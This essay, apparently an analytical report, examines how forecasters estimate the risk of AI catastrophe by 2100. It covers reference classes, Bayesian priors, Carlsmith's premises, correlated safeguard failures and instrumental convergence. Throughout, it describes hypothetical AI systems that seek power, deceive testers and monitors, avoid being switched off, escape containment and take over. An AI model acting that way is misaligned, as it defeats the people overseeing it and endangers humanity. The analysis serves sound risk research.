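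Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group used a different comparison, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. North America lost roughly 70% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals around the end of the last ice age, after people arrived. South America and Australia each lost more than 80%. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed to these losses.

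To turn these losses into a forecast, suppose there is a 30% chance that by 2100 AI will outclass people as thoroughly as people outclassed mammoths. Multiplying that by North America's 70% loss rate gives a 21% chance of extinction, almost the same as the concerned group's final median of 20%.

But Africa lost only about a fifth of its large mammals, and with that rate the same calculation gives 6%. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside people and had time to become wary of them, whereas American animals met skilled hunters all at once. If that is right, people facing AI that improves gradually might be more like the African animals. Many of the extinctions also took hundreds or thousands of years, so they are weak evidence about what could happen by 2100. Large mammals were unusually vulnerable because they breed slowly, while rats have thrived alongside people.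 People also design AI, whereas mammoths had no control over what their hunters were like.

A third class consists of earlier alarms about technology. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people expected power cuts and bank failures. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. It is hard to say whether this "Y2K" scare was a false alarm, because the repairs fixed real faults but countries that had spent much less also had few problems. A list of false alarms may therefore include warnings that seem mistaken only because people acted on them and prevented a disaster.

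Even a long list of false alarms does not justify a very low forecast. Suppose people have warned 20 times that a technology would wipe out humanity, and have always been wrong. Laplace's rule then gives the next warning a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or 4.5%. It would take 998 false alarms to bring that down to 0.1%. The survivorship problem is worse here, because nobody would be left to record a correct warning of extinction. Warnings about smaller disasters don't have this problem, and some have come true. In 1974, chemists warned that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

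### Is this an unusual century?

A forecaster can also ask how surprising it would be for such powerful AI to arrive at all. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), part of the series that the skeptics read before their debate, Karnofsky asked how strong the evidence for its arrival would have to be. He considered AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

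He grants that "That's too wild" is a reasonable first reaction, and says it was his own. He thinks people react this way when a simple comparison makes a claim look very unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, you might think of the millions of other startups, almost none of which became anything like Google. The claim therefore starts with a low prior, and the founder has the burden of proof, which they can try to meet by explaining how their company is different.

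Karnofsky also gives a 15% to 30% chance that ours is the "most important century" in one sense or another, mainly because of AI. The obvious comparison is with all the other centuries. There have been between 500 and 50,000 so far, depending on whom you count as human. If the future is as long as the past, the starting probability for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization could last for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks possible, it is below 1 in 10 million.

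He replies that the centuries are not alike. If humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive today are among the very first, and early centuries are more likely to be decisive. The world economy has also grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He thinks it reasonable to expect that people will found a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most to its founding.

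By changing the class, Karnofsky raises the prior 10,000-fold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion. To reach 15% or 30%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, about as much as the median skeptic would need to join the concerned group. The new prior also depends on the galaxy-wide civilization eventually existing. Someone who gave that only a 1% chance would have a prior of 1 in 100,000.

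### A prior from 70 years of failure

Karnofsky's best argument for a lighter burden comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined someone who knows nothing about the field except how long people have been trying to build AI that can do whatever people can, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. He called this person's forecast a "semi-informative prior".

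In the simplest version, p is the chance of success in the first year of trying and n is the number of years that have failed. The chance of success in the next year is then

1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which p is a half. Davidson preferred a much lower value, around 1/300, after considering how often researchers achieve other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures.

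AI became a research field in 1956, so there have now been 70 years of failure. With p = 1/300, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 1 in 370. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year drops to 1 in 371, and so on. The probability that all 74 years up to 2100 fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443

Nearly everything cancels, leaving 369/443, or about 83%. So the chance of success by 2100 is about 17%.

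The answer depends heavily on p. It would be 30% if p were 1/100, and about 6% if p were 1/1,000. Seventy years of failure rule out powerful AI being very easy to build, but we can't tell from them whether the problem takes 100 years or 1,000. This is a good reply to people who say that AI will not arrive soon because researchers have been trying for decades. But Davidson's method does not avoid the problem of choosing a class, because he used other classes to choose p.

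Davidson also measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power. Both have grown quickly, so the coming decades may contain a large share of all the effort made up to that point. The table below lists his best estimates, which account for this growth, beside Karnofsky's forecasts. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to move from Davidson's estimate to Karnofsky's.

| Powerful AI by | Davidson's prior (range) | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
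|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 |

Seeing a coin land heads three times in a row gives a ratio of 8 in favor of its being two-headed rather than fair. Karnofsky is therefore right that his forecasts don't need extraordinary evidence if we start from Davidson's prior.

He adds that the report's results depend less than you might expect on when people began trying. Even if they began 10,000 years ago with the first civilizations, the coming decades would still contain much of the total research and computing. This holds only if you measure effort by research and computing. If you count years instead, as in the formula above, 10,000 years of failure would cut the chance of success by 2100 from 17% to 0.7%.

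### Economic growth and past hype

The kind of AI Karnofsky has in mind might make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more. The economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and growth in rich countries has recently been slowing. If such AI were close, you might expect growth to be accelerating already. Karnofsky accepts that the lack of acceleration is a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

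Karnofsky responds by looking further back. Growth was close to zero for much of history, so over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report he cites, projects this acceleration forward and gets explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another report he cites defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years, and concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. The same economic history can therefore support either side, depending on how much of it you use. Karnofsky treats the projection only as a reason not to assume that the past two centuries are normal, not as a forecast.

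He also considers the complaint that technologists have always thought powerful AI was imminent. According to the history he relies on, this happened mainly between 1956 and 1973, and people now exaggerate how wild the predictions were. Few experts after that expected human-level AI in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs meant to be commercially useful at narrow tasks. One period of excessive optimism is a poor reason to dismiss every later forecast, but it shows that leading researchers can be badly wrong about their own field.

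The last comparison is with everyone who has claimed that their own cause is hugely important, most of whom must have been wrong. Karnofsky replies that readers should check whether his claim has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than the others. This reply is less convincing, because supporters of nearly every cause believe that theirs does.

Open Philanthropy produced the reports on Davidson's priors, economic growth and past AI forecasts, and Karnofsky discloses that he was its co-chief executive. Because the reports come from the same organization, they are not independent reasons to expect powerful AI, though its researchers may well be right.

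### The two groups disagree more about pace than direction

Karnofsky was trying to meet a burden of proof that the skeptics in 2023 mostly did not impose. Rosenberg and colleagues asked skeptics and concerned participants for the chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically important areas. The median skeptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. Both figures are above Karnofsky's forecast and far above Davidson's prior, although the definitions differ.

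Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

Anyone who shared both of the skeptics' median views would expect people to remain in charge for about 350 years while living alongside AI that outperforms them at nearly all mental work. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that it would still need people for a "long tail" of tasks. One said their view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. They expected that vastly more capable AI would take longer to build, then take more time to develop the wrong goals, and then take a long time to try to kill everyone.

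This helps explain why the two groups gave similar chances of severe harm over the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics could not have got their 30% from the record of human survival, since Laplace's rule gives only about a 0.3% chance of extinction over ten more centuries. The 30% does include outcomes much milder than extinction. Still, both groups seem to have expected the record to stop being a good guide, the concerned group within a few decades and the skeptics eventually.

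The groups also disagreed about AI's likely goals, society's response and how hard it would be to kill everyone, so pace explains only part of their disagreement. The thousand-year question combined several kinds of harm, so the two groups could have reached similar totals while worrying about different ones. Still, the skeptics' low forecasts for 2100 are much less reassuring about 2200.

### Arguments about whether history applies

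Public arguments about AI sometimes divide in a similar way. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They developed their method on interviews with five guests with very different views of AI, including Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Two language models separately broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the results and wrote a final version. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

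For two topics, extinction and jobs, the models then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and looked for the earliest premise on which the two speakers disagreed. On jobs, 23 of the 39 disagreements began with a claim about causes, and about 70% of those concerned whether history is a reliable guide. Optimists argued that earlier technologies had destroyed many jobs but created more, and pessimists replied that AI could do the new jobs too.

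In the debate about extinction, disagreements also began most often with a claim about causes (37% of 1,072), and only about 1% began with a moral disagreement. But Truong and colleagues found that these speakers were mainly divided over a different question, which was whether people can design AI to behave as intended or whether its behaviour will emerge in ways its designers cannot foresee.

Past cases still matter to that question. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who finds the extinction scenarios implausible, pointed out that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. The models added the unstated premise that AI safety would develop in a similar way. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI is impossible to control, argued that people do not directly design modern AI, because it emerges from a training process they poorly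 understand. If he is right, the history of jet engines is a poor guide to AI safety.

The study is a useful overview of the arguments, but its percentages should be read with some caution. The disagreements about jobs came from only 13 conclusions, each of which appeared in several pairs. The three models agreed with one another at least 75% of the time, so they were fairly consistent, but they could still have been wrong. They classified the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy over whether AI can be controlled as "factual", although it could just as well count as a forecast.

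In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Homeland Security Newswire's response, *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation. But it objects that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that experts have a particular duty to be careful because most people cannot check their claims. It cites as a model the physicists who calculated in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

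The article rightly separates severity from probability. But it assumes that Amodei's warning is extraordinary without citing past cases to show that it is. Criminals have already built botnets out of millions of computers, so a very large botnet would not be extraordinary, though one that controlled much of the internet would be. His warning is at least easier to test than a forecast for 2100, because we will know by September 2027 whether it has come true. If it hasn't, people may disagree about whether he was wrong or precautions worked, as they did after Y2K.

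### Choosing between comparisons

A forecaster can easily pick a reference class to suit a conclusion, such as the survival record for a low forecast or the mammals of North America for a high one. Choosing the class before working out its forecast would help, but people who have followed this debate already know roughly what each one gives.

Another remedy is to combine estimates from several reference classes. The survival record gives 0.03% and North America's mammals give 21%, for a simple average of about 10.5%. Some forecasters would instead use the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of the two odds multiplied together, which gives about 0.9%. These two reasonable methods produce answers that differ by a factor of more than ten.

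The simple average is the better method for someone who is unsure which comparison is right, and it makes very low forecasts hard to defend. If you give the mammal comparison a weight of 1% and the survival record 99%, you get about 0.24%, twice the skeptics' final median of 0.12%. To match that median, you would have to lower the mammal comparison's weight to about 0.4%.

A skeptic could fairly reply that the 21% came partly from an assumed 30% chance that AI would outclass people so completely, and that it ignored how slowly many of the mammals died out. If only a tenth of the danger came before 2100, the 21% would fall to about 2%, and the mammal comparison could have a weight of about 4%. The skeptic could also object that the same arithmetic would give some weight to any frightening comparison someone invents. That objection is fair, but the loss of species after people arrived is a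 well-documented pattern and deserves more weight than an invented one.

Both sides also have to argue that "this time is different". The concerned group says it about human survival and past alarms, and skeptics say it about mammoths. People who say this are usually wrong, but not always. In 1750, someone who went by the previous few thousand years would have predicted almost no economic growth, and would have been wrong about every generation since. Suppose 1% of such claims turn out to be right. Someone who used that as their prior for an AI catastrophe would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to reach the concerned group's 20%. The median skeptic would need a ratio of 208.

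## Counting the steps to disaster or to survival

A forecaster can list the events that would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances, instead of looking for past cases that resemble AI. Skeptics in the 2023 collaboration often reasoned this way and got a tiny chance of extinction. Concerned participants often did the same calculation with the events needed for survival, and got a small chance of survival.

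A member of the concerned group, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call by the pseudonym Teshi, named the two approaches. Skeptics, according to Teshi, think that "for humans to go extinct, events A, B, C, and D need to happen". The product of the four probabilities is low, so extinction is unlikely. Teshi called this "default-success", since humanity survives unless all four events happen. The concerned group tends to think that "for humans to *not* go extinct, events X, Y, Z need to happen". Under this approach, which Teshi called "default-failure", the low product is the probability of survival, so extinction is likely.

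Other participants made similar arguments less formally. Flint, a skeptic, thought that extinction would take a long chain of events and that "for each step we would need to have some of the worst possible outcomes". Wesley, from the concerned group, agreed that the future could go many ways but thought that "very few of them leave humans alive". Three skeptics named the number of steps as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

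### All or any

Suppose four safeguards protect people from a dangerous AI system: the developer's tests, limits on which computers the system can reach, staff who monitor it, and an off switch. Each has a 30% chance of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. If disaster happens only when all four fail, its probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.8%. If a single failure is enough to cause disaster, people survive only when all four work. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of disaster.

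| Failures needed for disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| At least one | 76% |
| At least two | 35% |
| At least three | 8.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Two people who agree on every component can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 90. Better measurements of the safeguards would not resolve the disagreement. If each safeguard failed only 15% of the time, the two estimates would be 48% and 0.05%, a proportionally larger gap. To resolve it, they need to find out whether disaster requires every safeguard to fail or only one.

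The answer may depend on which part of the problem they are looking at. If one system has four safeguards that back each other up, all four have to fail before it escapes. But if four companies each build such a system, one escape might be enough to cause a disaster. With four independent safeguards at each company, the chance of at least one escape is about 3.2%, four times the figure for a single company.

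### Futures on nobody's list

A coherent forecaster has to get the same answer whether they count the steps to disaster or to survival, because the two chances must add up to 100%. "Disaster needs all four safeguards to fail" means the same as "survival needs at least one of them to work". Someone who calculates a 0.8% chance of disaster from the first description must calculate a 99.2% chance of survival from the second.

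Skeptics and concerned participants can miss this because they make different lists. A skeptic might describe a disaster that takes four steps, each with a 30% chance, and put its probability at 0.8%. A concerned participant might describe a way of surviving that needs three things to go right, each with a 60% chance, and put its probability at 22%. Together these cover only about 22% of possible futures. In the other 78%, neither happens, and the skeptic has counted those futures as survival while the concerned participant has counted them as disaster.

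Wesley ran into this problem on a video call with Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were good enough and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time, so Wesley could not see how Blake had arrived at such a low number. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to a million possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why, even if the future is unpredictable, 99% of the surprises should leave people alive.

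It's a good question, but it doesn't show that most surprises would be fatal. Wesley argued that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, there would usually be no humans in it. But the future will start from a world of eight billion people who are trying to stay alive, not from a random arrangement of atoms, and humanity has survived its surprises so far. On the other hand, if AI more capable than people is pursuing its own goals, surprises may tend to favor the AI. Deciding how to divide probability between fatal and survivable futures that nobody has listed is largely the problem of priors again.

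Some people assume success without listing the steps it would require. In April 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that most machine-learning researchers did not seem to have a confident argument that AI would go well. He thought they had only a vague sense that it would, and that nobody needed to change course without overwhelming evidence to the contrary. This was one worried person's impression of a large field, though he pointed out that nearly half of the researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome. People who give such odds and still wait for overwhelming evidence before acting have confused the evidential burden with the practical one.

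### When the steps are connected

The four-safeguard calculation assumed that the safeguards would fail independently, but a company in a hurry may test its system badly, monitor it badly and give it too much access. An AI that can deceive the testers may also be able to deceive the monitors. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a power-seeking AI with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The AI would be working against the people trying to contain it.

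Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four safeguards either all fail or all work, and a 90% chance that they are independent. Each still fails 30% of the time. This modest correlation more than quadruples the chance that all four fail, from 0.8% to 3.7%, but lowers the chance that at least one fails only from 76% to 71%. If the safeguards always failed or worked together, both figures would be 30%, so the chance of disaster would be the same whether it required all four failures or just one.

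Default-failure reasoning can go wrong in the same way. If survival requires three independent things, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 12.5%. But a society that solves the technical problem of alignment may well also have taken the danger seriously and made its companies cooperate. If the three always occurred together, the chance would be 50%.

Connections between steps can also make disaster less likely. Kim, another skeptic, argued that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people, because they would be no threat to it. A weaker AI would have more reason to try but less chance of succeeding. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being able to kill everyone and a 50% chance of wanting to. The chance of both is 25% if the two are independent, but it could be close to zero if Kim is right that an AI able to kill everyone would rarely want to. Pascal, from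 the concerned group, expected ability to come with patience, so that an AI able to kill 60% of people would be smart enough to wait until it could be sure of killing the rest.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, split the case for AI catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. These conditional probabilities account for connections between the steps, provided he estimated them correctly. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

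The first two columns of the table are Carlsmith's. The third is calculated from his numbers and gives, for each premise, the chance that it is false and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Chance that the argument fails here |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 35.0% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 13.0% |
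| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8.1% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the second column gives about 5%, and adding up the third gives about 95%, so the two calculations agree. Carlsmith used "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without human extinction. His question was therefore broader in that respect than the 2023 collaboration's, though it covered 30 fewer years.

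Although Carlsmith was worried about AI, his argument has the form that Teshi associated with skeptics, and his 5% is between the two groups' final medians of 0.12% and 20%. About two-thirds of the total probability is on two of the ways out, that nobody can build such systems by 2070 and that it isn't much harder to build safe ones. For someone who rejected both and was also sure about the incentives, only the last three premises would remain. Carlsmith's numbers for those premises give a 25% probability of catastrophe, the same as the concerned group's initial median.

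The total is also very sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. If the last premise stays at 95%, raising each of the others by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%, which would require only slightly higher probabilities at most of the steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

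In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. He won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky uses this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, making an event seem unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

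Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky thinks people usually fail to do this. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than he looked at the beginning, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Forecasters also tend to avoid extreme numbers, even for steps that are almost certain, and they may treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it.

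*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the result can be persuasive even when it is badly wrong. Middling probabilities sound reasonable, so nobody objects to any one of them. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all ten will happen about 60% of the time, but someone who cautiously puts each step at 80% gets about 11%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method gives answers that are systematically too low, but it states only 75% confidence in being largely right and acknowledges that even very good forecasters use the method by default.

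Bensinger brought up the fallacy in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post announcing Carlsmith's report. He thought that being 95% sure of avoiding a catastrophe was "an awful lot of confidence", and asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to give a higher probability of catastrophe. Catastrophe seemed to him the natural continuation of current trends, so he thought that a study that put the chance of avoiding it at 94% or 95% had probably used a flawed method. He accepted that careful study can sometimes justify that much confidence. For example, if an urn contains balls of 17 colors, you can be fairly sure that the next one won't be magenta.

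Carlsmith agreed that dividing a claim into stages can mislead, but replied that refusing to divide it can hide how many things it depends on. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of what would have to be true for no catastrophe to occur. He also considered scenarios that his premises left out, such as a company deploying a dangerous system by accident or scientists building one out of curiosity. He doubted that these made up more than about half of the risk, and was inclined to add only a percentage point or two for them.

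This answers the complaint about missing routes reasonably well, since even if half the risk were missing, the total would only double to about 10%. It doesn't show that the individual numbers are right. Carlsmith said he held them lightly and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%, which is wide enough to include both groups' final medians in the 2023 collaboration.

Another commenter on the *Draft report* pointed out that good forecasters often divide questions into steps, though this person had never used more than four. In geopolitics, people tend to exaggerate the chance of dramatic events, and thinking about each step lowers their estimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a related bias in a 1974 passage quoted by the website Farnam Street. People overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will.

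That bias can distort forecasts in either direction, because people tend to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome requires many steps. The skeptics are right to correct for this if extinction needs many things to go wrong, but if survival needs many things to go right, people will tend to be too optimistic. So we can't use this bias to decide which way to adjust a forecast until we know how the steps combine. It does help explain why superforecasters might trust a method that usually improved their scores in geopolitics.

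### Many routes to disaster

Nate Soares, who ran Bensinger's institute at the time, had a more basic objection to Carlsmith's approach. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, reports Soares's concern that Carlsmith had presented catastrophe as requiring a series of events, when it may be more natural to see it as something that can happen in many ways. Lifland, who had a similar worry, thought people should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and not just how it could avoid catastrophe. A country that stops one dangerous system still has to deal with the next one.

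Several unlikely routes to disaster can add up to a large risk. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. But it is easy to overestimate the chance of each route and so inflate the total, which is the mistake that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* is named for. If the true chance of each route is only 1%, the total is under 10%, and few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance when nothing like it has ever happened. The routes may also overlap. An engineered virus and an attack on the power grid look like separate dangers, but if both depend on someone losing control of the same kind of AI, listing them separately adds less to the total risk than it seems to.

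Skeptics were also wary of persuasive stories. Pascal, summarizing their view for the other side, wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. For example, "AI kills everyone with a virus from an automated laboratory" can't be more probable than "AI kills everyone".

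Teshi, who put the chance of extinction at around 60%, did not claim to know how it would happen. They expected that people would lose control to significantly more capable AI, and that its aims would then shape the planet, much as human aims do now. Ume, also in the concerned group, added that a superintelligent AI could use strategies no human would think of. If Teshi and Ume are right, refuting one scenario should lower estimates of the risk only a little, because the scenario was just an example. The general claim then needs other support, and the skeptics distrusted the concerned group's theoretical arguments for it.

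### Would people stop it in time?

Skeptics thought their opponents' list left out an important step, how people respond when an AI starts causing harm. James compared society to an immune system. If an AI did something bad by 2030, James would not necessarily expect worse to follow, because "something bad is going to trigger humans to do something about it". Blake thought people had a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group appeared to believe. Other skeptics expected companies and hackers to test important systems heavily, and governments to regulate them.

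James also described a "warning paradox". His forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people work on the problem, and their forecasts might be high partly because people like him were not worried. This makes some sense, but it can't reassure everyone at once, because if the researchers all adopted James's forecast and stopped working on the problem, he would lose one of his reasons for it.

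Some evidence suggests the skeptics' complaint was fair. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". Nobody in the concerned group named policy responses as their main disagreement with the skeptics.

But several of them had considered how people would respond and expected the response to be inadequate. Riley noted that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them and have come close to nuclear war. A company might also accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of becoming rich, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. Vincent worried that less responsible developers would soon have powerful models too.

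The concerned participants' answers to one question suggest that they gave more weight to how humans would respond when they had more time to think. The question was about AIs killing large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, this was one of the most alarming possibilities on the list. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said that it would lower their forecast, to 17%. Of the seven who answered, four would have lowered their forecast and three would have raised it, and answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have reasoned that deadly but survivable accidents would frighten governments into acting, or would show that AI was not going to take over without warning.

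If people can stop an AI takeover only after a warning, the risk depends on how often a warning comes as well as on how well people respond. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI will try to take over, an 80% chance that it will first cause some visible harm, and a 90% chance that people who have seen the harm will stop it. The risk of a successful takeover is then 8.4%. If only half of attempts come with a warning, the risk is 16.5%, even though people are just as good at responding.

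Carlsmith's fifth premise includes this step, since he discusses warning shots and efforts at correction before asking whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. He gave a 60% chance that it would not. If he had thought it certain to grow, his total would have been about 13% instead of 5%. To reach the skeptics' 0.12% by changing this premise alone, he would have to be 99% sure that people would regain control from systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Skeptics could reach 0.12% with much less confidence that people would regain control if they also thought such systems were unlikely to seek power.

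## Theoretical arguments and demonstrated dangers as evidence

Airlines judge an aircraft largely by its record, and engineers can run a new jet engine on a test stand for thousands of hours before it carries a passenger. AI that could overpower humanity has no record yet, and a full test of it would risk the disaster people fear.

People therefore have to use indirect evidence. Besides drawing analogies with past cases, they can use theory to work out how such an AI would behave, or study the weaker precursors that companies have already built. But a theory can leave out something important, and a precursor may be harmless only because it is weak.

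Blake, a skeptic, quoted a researcher who said that most fields can check their theories by observation or with trusted mathematics, but that AI risk had neither. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theory seldom persuaded skeptics, who said they would change their forecasts if real systems showed dangerous abilities. The concerned group gave theory much more weight. The two groups therefore disagreed about both what kind of evidence could meet the burden of proof and how much of it existed.

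### Why almost any goal might lead an AI to seek power

The main theoretical argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it.

Suppose a company gives a very capable AI the goal of curing a disease. More computers would let it analyse more data, more money would pay for more experiments, and it can't finish the job if somebody switches it off. An AI with the goal of proving theorems would have the same reasons to gain computers and money and to stay switched on. Nobody has to program either system to seek power or survival, because both are useful for almost any other goal.

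For that to lead to a catastrophe, the AI also has to act on these reasons, people have to be in its way, and it has to be able to defeat them. Xander, from the concerned group, expected an AI to have other uses for the matter and energy people depend on, but not to hate people. Vincent thought an early advanced AI would see people as a threat as long as they could retaliate.

One precaution would be to give AI only modest goals. Stella, who was also in the concerned group, doubted that this would be enough, because even a limited goal can give a system reasons to seek power. For example, if a system has to keep a warehouse at 20°C, another generator always helps a little, because the electricity could always fail. Stella also expected that someone would eventually build an AI with an open-ended goal, and that systems that were safe only because they could do very little would be unable to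 stop it.

Training could also give an AI a goal that its developers never chose. Stella pointed out that a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Similarly, an AI might learn to imitate people without having whatever makes them behave well, and then act very differently in situations unlike its training.

### Possible or likely?

Most skeptics accepted that an AI could behave like this, but objected that the theory doesn't show that it is likely. A moderator suggested to Blake that nearly every purpose needs energy, and that an AI with no interest in people could still kill them by accident, for instance by cooling the planet to suit its data centres. Blake agreed that this was possible but didn't expect it. Blake suggested that a superintelligent AI might want only a few solar panels and a quiet place to do mathematics, and said the concerned group seemed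 to find it much easier to imagine catastrophes than harmless futures.

Other skeptics argued that seeking power has drawbacks. Ash pointed out that predators choose their fights carefully because they might get hurt. Dean thought that deception would use up an AI's resources and make it perform worse at its task, and that people would usually detect it. If they are right, an AI that can rent computers has little reason to steal them. But how dangerous a fight is depends on the opponent's strength, so this argument is more reassuring about an AI that people can still defeat than about one they can't.

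Flint asked why an AI would stay to fight over the Earth when nearly all the resources in the universe are elsewhere. Xander answered that the Earth would matter most at the beginning, before the AI had reached anything else.

Some skeptics accepted much of the theory. One assumed that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, but expected it to have learned human values from human data and from earlier AI systems. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at about 15%, yet gave only a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. The other steps in the argument must therefore have lowered Gus's forecast by a factor of about 30. Raising the 15% to 100% and changing nothing else would bring the forecast to only 3.3%.

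Applying Bayes' rule to a theoretical argument requires knowing how often arguments of that kind are right. Stella acknowledged that long arguments about vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong. If people can find an equally persuasive argument for 90% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones, hearing such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a forecast of 0.1% only to 0.3%.

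The concerned group could fairly object that someone who has checked every step of an argument doesn't need to know how often such arguments are right. That is true of a proof, but instrumental convergence doesn't prove that AI will seek power. You can check that money and computers are useful for most goals, but not whether a future AI will pursue its goals hard enough for this to matter. Tests on existing systems might provide some of that information, so the organisers asked participants which results would change their minds.

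### Measuring what a discovery is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these questions and about an hour each on four. They estimated the chance that the event would happen, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen then follows from a rule of probability:

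risk now = (chance of event × risk if it happens) + (chance of no event × risk if it doesn't)

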